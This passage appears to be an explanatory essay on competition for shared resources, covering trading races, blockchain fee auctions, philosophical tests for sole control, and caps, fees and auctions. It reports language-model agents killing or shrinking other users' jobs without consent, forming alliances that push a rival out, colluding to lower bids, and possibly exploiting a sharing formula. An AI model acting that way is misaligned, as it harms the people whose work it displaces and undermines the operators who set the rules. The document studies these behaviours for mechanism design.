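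A typical race was worth only about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change. But Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races are worth around $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets. They also estimated that a market design without such races would reduce the cost of trading with standing offers by 17%.

The $5 billion is mainly a transfer. The winner of a race gains what the trader with the outdated offer loses, and traders who post offers pass the expected loss on to investors through slightly worse prices. The waste is what firms spend to be faster than one another. In 2010, the company Spread Networks completed a cable between New York and Chicago that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip for a message from 16 to 13 thousandths of a second. Most of that time saving is useless to society if it mainly changes which firm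 reaches an outdated price first. According to contest theory, such spending could use up much of the prize, but the London records don't include how much firms spent.

Six firms accounted for more than 80% of all race wins and losses, and a newcomer would need expensive equipment to compete with them. But the leading firms also lost many races, mostly to one another, so no single firm controlled the outdated offers.

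### Bots competing for a place in a block

Blockchains made this kind of contest publicly visible. Ethereum, a public network for financial programs, groups transactions into blocks with limited space, and their order within a block can determine who gets a profitable trade. In *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues showed that trading bots were bidding up fees to get ahead of one another. They called these contests priority gas auctions, after gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computation.

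In such a contest, the fees are a transfer from the bots to whoever produces the block. But a losing bot's transaction could still enter the block and fail, and the bot paid for the computation it had used. This wasted block space, because nobody gained from the failed trade and another user could have used the space. The contest was therefore more wasteful than an ordinary auction, where a losing bid takes up none of the goods for sale.

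Bots still compete on cheaper networks, where fees are lower. When an attempt costs almost nothing, a bot can send many speculative transactions in the hope that one finds a profitable trade. Flashbots, an organisation that studies and builds systems for ordering transactions, reported in *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) that such bots consumed more than half of the computing capacity on leading networks of one widely used type while paying less than a tenth of the fees. Not all of this capacity is wasted, because some of their transactions correct prices that have drifted apart. Still, because fees are low, the contest mostly uses up capacity and produces little fee income. Adding capacity may not help ordinary users much if the bots use it up.

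On Ethereum itself, much of the bidding has moved to private auctions outside the blockchain, where a losing bid need not take up space in a block. This reduces the waste, but control remains concentrated. Specialised firms called builders now assemble most blocks and bid to have them included. Öz, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?*, found that three builders produced about 80% of the blocks sold this way between October 2023 and March 2024. A builder pays for each block it wins, so it may keep only a small part of the profit, but it decides the order of every transaction in the block.

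## When control by one agent is acceptable, and which access rules change the answer

Concentrated control can ruin the agents it shuts out, as in the GPU queue, or preserve a resource that many users would have depleted. Economists and philosophers have proposed several tests for when such control is acceptable, and these tests lead to different conclusions. An operator can also choose rules between open access and a single controller, such as caps, turns and fees, which change who gets the resource and sometimes how much of it there is.

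### A larger total

In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967), the economist Harold Demsetz argued that exclusive rights emerge when their benefits outweigh the burden of setting them up and policing them. His best-known example is beaver hunting on the Labrador Peninsula. While Indigenous hunters took beaver only for their own use, one family's hunting had little effect on the others. The fur trade made pelts valuable, hunting increased, and families came to hold separate territories, where each had a reason to let the beaver recover.

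Demsetz was explaining how property arises, but his account also suggests that control is acceptable if it leaves the group with more in total than it otherwise would have. If a rule forbade the sole owner of the model fishery to exclude anyone, the fishery's surplus of 8 per period would disappear rather than go to the people let back in.

But the total doesn't show who gets what. An owner who earns 8 could compensate the harvesters it sent away, but the total is the same whether or not it does. The calculation must also subtract what rivals spent on winning control, which can be almost as much as the whole gain.

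### Being no worse off

John Locke thought that someone who worked a piece of common land could make it his own, at least where he left "enough, and as good" for others. The philosopher Robert Nozick revived this proviso in a weaker form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his version, an owner may leave others with less to use, provided they are no worse off overall than if the resource had stayed open to all. They might, for example, earn more as the owner's employees than they did by harvesting. But nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes for a drink. This test is appealing because it protects each person separately, and someone who has lost nothing seems to have little to complain about.

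In 1995 the philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to using open access as the only baseline for judging private ownership, since the person shut out might have become the owner instead, or everyone might have owned the resource together. In the fishery, harvesters under open access only cover their costs. If they could do as well elsewhere, an owner could expel them all, keep the full surplus of 8 and still satisfy Nozick's proviso. Four harvesters who owned the fishery jointly would have had 2 each.

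Even the open-access baseline protects people whose alternatives are poor. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that workers do better under wasteful open access than under an efficient private owner, unless the owner shares some of the rent with them.

### Depending on the controller's will

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives a reason to object to control by one agent even when everyone gains. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests. A kind master may never hit his slave, but the slave still has to keep him in a good mood. Similarly, when one agent controls a server and shares it generously, the others have access only for as long as that agent chooses.

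Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the older view of freedom as non-interference, reply that the loss of freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the controller will almost certainly never cut anyone off, the others have lost very little. Pettit's theory may also rule out too much, since almost anyone is at the mercy of some group that could unite against them.

Pettit objects to discretion more than to control. He argues that power need not dominate if rules constrain it and those subject to it can contest its use. A scheduler that follows published rules and allows appeals has as much power over a queue as one that follows its operator's whims, but it leaves users less dependent on anyone's goodwill.

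### Doing without a controller

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) challenges the assumption that a commons needs either a private owner or a state to run it. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers listed fishing spots, spaced so that nets at one would not block fish from the next. Each September they drew lots for the spots. Each boat then moved one spot a day, east until January and west after that, so all the fishers got a turn at the best spots. They policed the system themselves, because a fisher due at a good spot would notice at once if another boat was there.

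Ostrom found that when users manage a shared resource themselves, the arrangements that last tend to have clear boundaries, rules that the users can change, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small. If users can manage a resource this way, control by one agent has to be justified against a well-run commons, a much higher standard than open access.

But many groups lack the conditions Alanya's fishers had. The fishers knew one another, expected to return every year and could see who was cheating. Well-run commons also exclude outsiders, so running a commons well doesn't settle what outsiders are owed. Among language-model agents, self-government helped while fish were abundant and stopped helping once the harvest could no longer support the whole group.

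### The guarded patch and the GPU queue

Perolat and colleagues found that the armed agent in their orchard kept its own patch well stocked while the eleven others stripped the rest, but they did not measure whether this helped the group. Applying the tests therefore requires some invented numbers. Suppose the orchard has twelve equal patches, each yielding 60 apples before it is bare. If twelve unarmed agents strip them all, they get 60 apples each and 720 in total.

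| | Guard's apples | Each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | – | 60 | 720 |
| Guard holds one patch | 200 | 60 | 860 |
| Guard holds two patches | 400 | 55 | 1,000 |

A guard that holds one patch raises the total harvest and leaves the others no worse off, because it no longer competes with them elsewhere. It passes both Demsetz's test and Nozick's. If it holds two patches, the total is higher still, but the others lose about 5 apples each, so the guard fails Nozick's test unless it gives them 60 of its 400 apples.

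Pettit would object to an agent controlling even one patch if it is the only one armed, because it could drive the others out of the remaining eleven whenever it liked. Ostrom would have all twelve agents agree to leave some apples on every tree, but these learners had no way to make an agreement.

In the GPU queue of Huang and colleagues, the alliance raised the total only if a finished job was worth more than $280 to the agent's principal. A and C each gave up $120 in cash compared with the plain queue, so they gained from the alliance if a finished job was worth more than $120. B lost $320. When a job is worth between $120 and $280, the alliance therefore benefits its members but lowers the total. If A and C had to repay B's loss, each would benefit only when a job was worth more than $280, so they would form the alliance exactly when it raised the total.

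B's loss and C's claim also depend on the disputed baseline. If the machine had served whole jobs in order of arrival, B would have finished its job and C would have got nothing. Against that baseline, B's loss is larger than $320, and C has no claim to the place it gained from A.

On Pettit's view, the promotion move is at fault because it let each agent decide, for any reason or none, what happened to a rival. The agents could instead have drawn lots to decide which of them would sit out. Two jobs would still have been finished, and each agent would have had a two-thirds chance of finishing. That gamble is a better choice than the plain queue when a finished job is worth more than $280, which is also when it raises the total.

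### Whose loss counts

B's loss matters first of all because somebody wanted B's job done; whether a software agent can itself be harmed is a separate, unsettled question. If A, B and C all worked for one firm, that firm would have lost one job and gained two, and it could decide for itself whether the trade was good. If they worked for three different firms, the same allocation would leave B's firm with the loss and the other two with the gains, so B's firm would have a complaint against someone else.

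This also affects how to count shares. A principal that runs a hundred agents doesn't have a hundred times the claim of one that runs a single agent. An even split among agents may be very uneven among the people they work for.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested agents that worked for different people. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared one overnight budget for model use that was too small for all their jobs. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank one another's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did.

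Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. This doesn't prove that the interference raised the score, and a language model judged whether there was consent. If the interference did raise the score, then increasing the total conflicts with respecting individual claims. A laboratory that owned all the jobs might welcome agents that cut the less valuable ones, but a researcher with an equal right to the budget would have good reason to object to another researcher's agent cutting theirs.

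Shutting someone out is easier to defend when it follows a known rule. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' settings, four users each wanted a software fix merged before a release, but there wasn't time for all four. Left to themselves, the teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5. When the agents knew the release manager's order of priority, and a lead agent announced at the start that the last fix would be dropped, teams with either model reached 97%. One user still got nothing, but the release manager's priorities determined which user, rather than a rival agent.

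The scoring in Paliskara and colleagues' clinic comes close to applying Nozick's proviso. An urgent patient could get an appointment only by displacing a routine patient, and a case counted as a success only if the clinic also rebooked the displaced patient. The Claude agents often displaced too few people. When Opus 5 agents failed an urgent patient, they usually booked a later day and left the routine appointment alone, so an agent that never displaces anyone is not always the fairest. A set of instructions that included insisting on a same-day visit and finishing the booking before ending the call raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%.

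### Putting one agent in charge

Paliskara and colleagues also tried a single coordinator that served every user. With the shared budget, it reached 64% of the best achievable value with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5, while teams with one agent per user reached 30% and 12%. This is good evidence for one controller on the first test. But the coordinator worked for all the users, so it was quite unlike a rival that had won the budget for itself.

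Control by one agent also makes everyone depend on one system. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) say companies may soon use AI agents to manage common resources such as communication networks and roads. They warn that without ways to govern these agents, a few powerful actors could gain exclusive access. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) raised the related danger of single points of failure. If many organisations depend on one model, a flaw in it affects all of them, and an attack on the service that provides it could disrupt public infrastructure.

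Averages can hide this danger. If a failed coordinator delivers nothing, the Opus 5 coordinator would have to be unavailable more than half the time before the team did better on average. But when it fails, every user loses at once, and none has an agent ready to take over. Users who couldn't withstand such a loss may reasonably prefer the team, even if its average is lower.

Central control isn't always the solution. In a third setting, agents placing a joint order or booking for a group often completed it before reading a message with one user's request. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with different remedies.

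| Remedy | Opus 5: request honoured | Sonnet 5: request honoured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may complete the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Nobody may complete it with messages unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Giving one agent sole control of the last step made no real difference, but requiring whichever agent took that step to read its messages first made a large one. The rule ensures that the agent knows about any request before it acts, though it can still refuse.

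Who can impose such a rule depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A single owner can set a cap by changing a configuration file, but several owners have to agree on one, and on public infrastructure there may be nobody to enforce it.

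### Caps and turns

A cap on how much one agent can take prevents the simplest kind of capture, a single enormous request, which is why Kumar and colleagues used one. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, an AI assistant with no cap could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user decide later, leaving other diners with nothing. A limit of one open reservation per person would stop this.

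Caps waste capacity when one agent could use more and the others don't need it. They also work badly for tasks that are useless unless finished. If each agent in the GPU queue could use at most a third of the 20 cheap hours, all three would complete a first stage, none would complete a job, and two hours would go unused. A cap of ten hours would let two agents finish and leave the third with nothing, and no equal cap would let all three finish.

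The easiest way for a principal to get around a per-agent cap is to run more agents, since each gets its own allowance. The cap therefore has to apply to each principal, which requires a reliable way to identify the principal behind each agent. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that still need filling.

Suggested limits are a poor substitute for enforced ones. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave people sharing a resource a default amount to take. A low default reduced harvesting only temporarily, and its effect faded faster than that of a high default. Huang and colleagues similarly found that warning language-model agents against exploiting the rules was often not enough to stop them while they still gained from it.

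Taking turns prevents any agent from holding a resource permanently, even when only one can use it at a time. If the GPU queue ran again every day and a different agent sat out each time, every agent would finish two jobs in three days. However, an agent's turn may come when it has nothing to run, or end before its work is done. Allowing agents to swap turns reduces that waste but lets two of them favour each other, as A and C did.

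Kumar and colleagues, whose agents added turn-taking deals to a bidding system, conclude that once agents can talk privately and remember past rounds, the operator's rule may no longer determine how the resource is allocated. They recommend continual audits of such arrangements.

### Fees and auctions

A fee can sometimes achieve the same result as a sole owner without giving anyone sole control. The model fishery stops attracting new boats sooner when there is a fee on each unit of effort.

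| Fee per unit of effort | Stock | Harvest | Fees collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 8 | 6 |

With a fee of 0.4, anyone may fish, but the stock and harvest are the same as under the sole owner. The surplus of 8 goes to whoever collects the fee. If the users share it equally, they are better off than under open access, and no one has to win a contest for control. If the fee is too high, fish worth catching are left uncaught, and if it is too low, too many boats go out. Setting it correctly requires knowing how the stock regrows.

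Fees also exclude anyone who can't pay, however valuable their work. Each agent in the GPU queue had exactly enough money for six hours at $30, so a price of $31 would have stopped all three from starting. And agents can avoid a fee by doing the same damage in a way the fee doesn't cover. For example, a charge for each job submitted encourages agents to submit fewer, longer jobs.

An auction sets the price without anyone having to calculate it. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each agent does best by bidding what the slot is worth to it, because its bid determines whether it wins, not what it pays. The slot goes to the agent that values it most, at least if every agent can afford to bid that much. If one agent has a much larger budget, it may win simply because it has more money.

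Bidders can lower the price in an auction by agreeing not to compete. Suppose a slot is worth 100, 90 and 40 to three agents. If all three bid, the first should win and pay 90. If the first persuades the second to stay out, it pays 40 and the two can split the 50 saved. The slot still goes to the agent that values it most, so none of the machine's time is wasted. Whoever receives the payment loses 50, and the third agent shares that loss if the proceeds go back to the users.

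### Sharing in proportion to bids

The engineer Frank Kelly's mechanism for sharing network capacity avoids an outright winner. Each agent i submits a bid xᵢ, pays it, and receives a share of the capacity C:

dᵢ = C xᵢ / (x₁ + … + xₙ)

Every agent that bids gets a share. An agent gains nothing by splitting its bid among several false identities, since its share depends only on its total bid. But strategic bidding can lose up to a quarter of the value that the best division would create. A share may also be too small to be useful. Three equal bids for the 20 cheap GPU hours would give each agent less than seven hours, too few for any of them to finish its job.

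Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested the mechanism with agents running on Gemini Pro, each in a separate session. In the two-agent version, the whole resource was worth 2 to each agent, so that an agent's profit was

2xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂) − xᵢ

This is Tullock's contest with a prize of 2, except that someone receives the bids. In equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5 and earns 0.5, and neither can gain by changing its bid alone. When Yao and colleagues told agents to consider only the current round, the agents settled at this equilibrium.

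With a different prompt, the agents lowered their bids together. In one run, one agent dropped to 0.1 and the other to 0.2. The lower bidder received only a third of the resource but earned 0.57, more than before, and decided to keep its bid at 0.1, hoping the other would match it. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource and earns 0.9.

This is weak evidence that language models cooperate without being told to. The prompt told the agents that they would all profit by lowering their bids by the same factor. It also told them to signal with a low bid, match a rival that bid low, and punish one that exploited them. When the prompt mentioned many rounds but didn't include this advice, agents changed their bids only slowly.

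Lower bids reduced the operator's income but did not change how the resource was shared, as each agent got half before and after. Yao and colleagues describe the result as maximising social welfare, but their calculation leaves out the operator. An operator that relies on bids to pay for the network would probably regard the lower bids as collusion.

When bids are low, an agent can also capture most of the resource with a small bid. If one agent bids 0.1, the other's most profitable reply is about 0.35, which gives it 78% of the resource and a profit of 1.2. Only the threat of retaliation in later rounds deters this. In Yao and colleagues' related game, agents that had been cooperating became selfish as the last round approached.

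The operator can make such deals harder by revealing less. In groups of more than two, agents cooperated when they could see each other's bids, but behaved erratically when they saw only the total. An agent can calculate its profit from the total, but can't tell who broke an agreement, so it doesn't know whom to punish.

### Rights for the first finder

Some resources, such as a mineral deposit or a promising line of research, have to be found before anyone can use them. Under Nozick's test, the finder of such a resource has a better claim than an agent that seizes an orchard, because others might have had nothing to use without the finder. The claim is weaker if someone else would soon have found the resource.

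Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025), in *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, studied exclusive rights with people instead of software agents. Groups of four searched a map of hexagons for treasure over 50 rounds, and each search cost between 5 and 35 points. Treasures lay in clusters of three. The first found in a cluster was worth 320 points, and the other two were worth 80 each and were much easier to find. Players could see each other's successful searches but not their failures. In one condition, whoever found the first treasure in a cluster gained the sole right to search around it, while in the other, anyone could search there.

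People searched for new clusters 60% of the time with the exclusive right and 53% without it, a difference too small to be statistically reliable, although in theory the right should encourage such searches. Lampert and colleagues think people respond more to how often a search succeeds than to how much it pays, and the right raised only the payment. The right did reduce searching for the remaining treasures, from 90% to 78%.

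Protection mainly helped by stopping people from duplicating each other's work. Groups needed 8.4 searches per treasure without it and about 7 with it. But a finder who faced a high search cost in some round kept out others who could have searched at lower cost. Lampert and colleagues suggest that sharing information about failed searches might avoid the duplication without excluding anyone. Participants also could not get round the rule by claiming a site before finding anything there, but where a claim requires less proof, rivals are likely to make it too early.

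### A manager that learned to share

People designed all these rules. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) instead trained a program to find one. In their game, a manager divides a pool of up to 200 units among four people, who each decide how much of their share to return. Whatever they return to the pool grows by 40%. The game ends if the pool runs out. The players cannot talk or punish one another, so the manager's rule has to keep them contributing.

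Koster and colleagues compared three fixed rules with one that a program learned from simulated players that imitated real people. Forty groups of people then played under each rule for up to 40 rounds.

| Rule for dividing the pool | Lasted with at least one active player | Lasted with all four active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% |
| In proportion to what each last returned | 60% | 0% |
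| Learned rule | 65% | About 36% |

Equal shares rewarded people who returned nothing, and the pool usually collapsed. The proportional rule kept more pools alive but often left only one person in the game. Koster and colleagues recall the uncomfortable maxim that "the monopolist is the conservationist's best friend." People dropped out because anyone who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, and then had nothing to return.

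The proportional rule can produce a near-monopoly even if everyone contributes. Suppose one player always returns 70% of her share and another 60%. The ratio between their shares grows by a factor of 7/6 each round, so after 20 rounds the first receives about 22 times as much as the second. Kelly's mechanism could do the same if agents had to pay for each round's bids with what they earned from their previous share.

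The learned rule produced about 150% more surplus for the players than the proportional rule, with much less inequality. It shared more equally when the pool was full and favoured contributors when it was low. It also excluded players who returned nothing, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then offered them a generous share to bring them back.

From this, Koster and colleagues built a simple formula. If the pool holds R units, a fraction (R/200)²² of it is shared equally and the rest is given out in proportion to what each player last returned. With 200 units, everyone gets the same amount. With 190, about a third is shared equally, and with 150 almost none is. This formula did as well as the learned rule in one experiment. In another, a retrained version of the program earned the players somewhat more but divided the earnings less equally.

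Players preferred the formula and judged it fairer and easier to understand. That fits Pettit's concern with discretion, since people could predict what the formula would give them. But Koster and colleagues had explained how the formula worked, while telling the other players only that the manager aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Players may therefore have preferred the formula as much because it was explained to them as because of the rule itself.

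The formula also has a weakness that software agents might find sooner than people did. When the pool is full, an agent receives an equal share even if it returned nothing in the last round. An agent could contribute while the pool is low, then stop once the pool is full and leave the others to keep it full.
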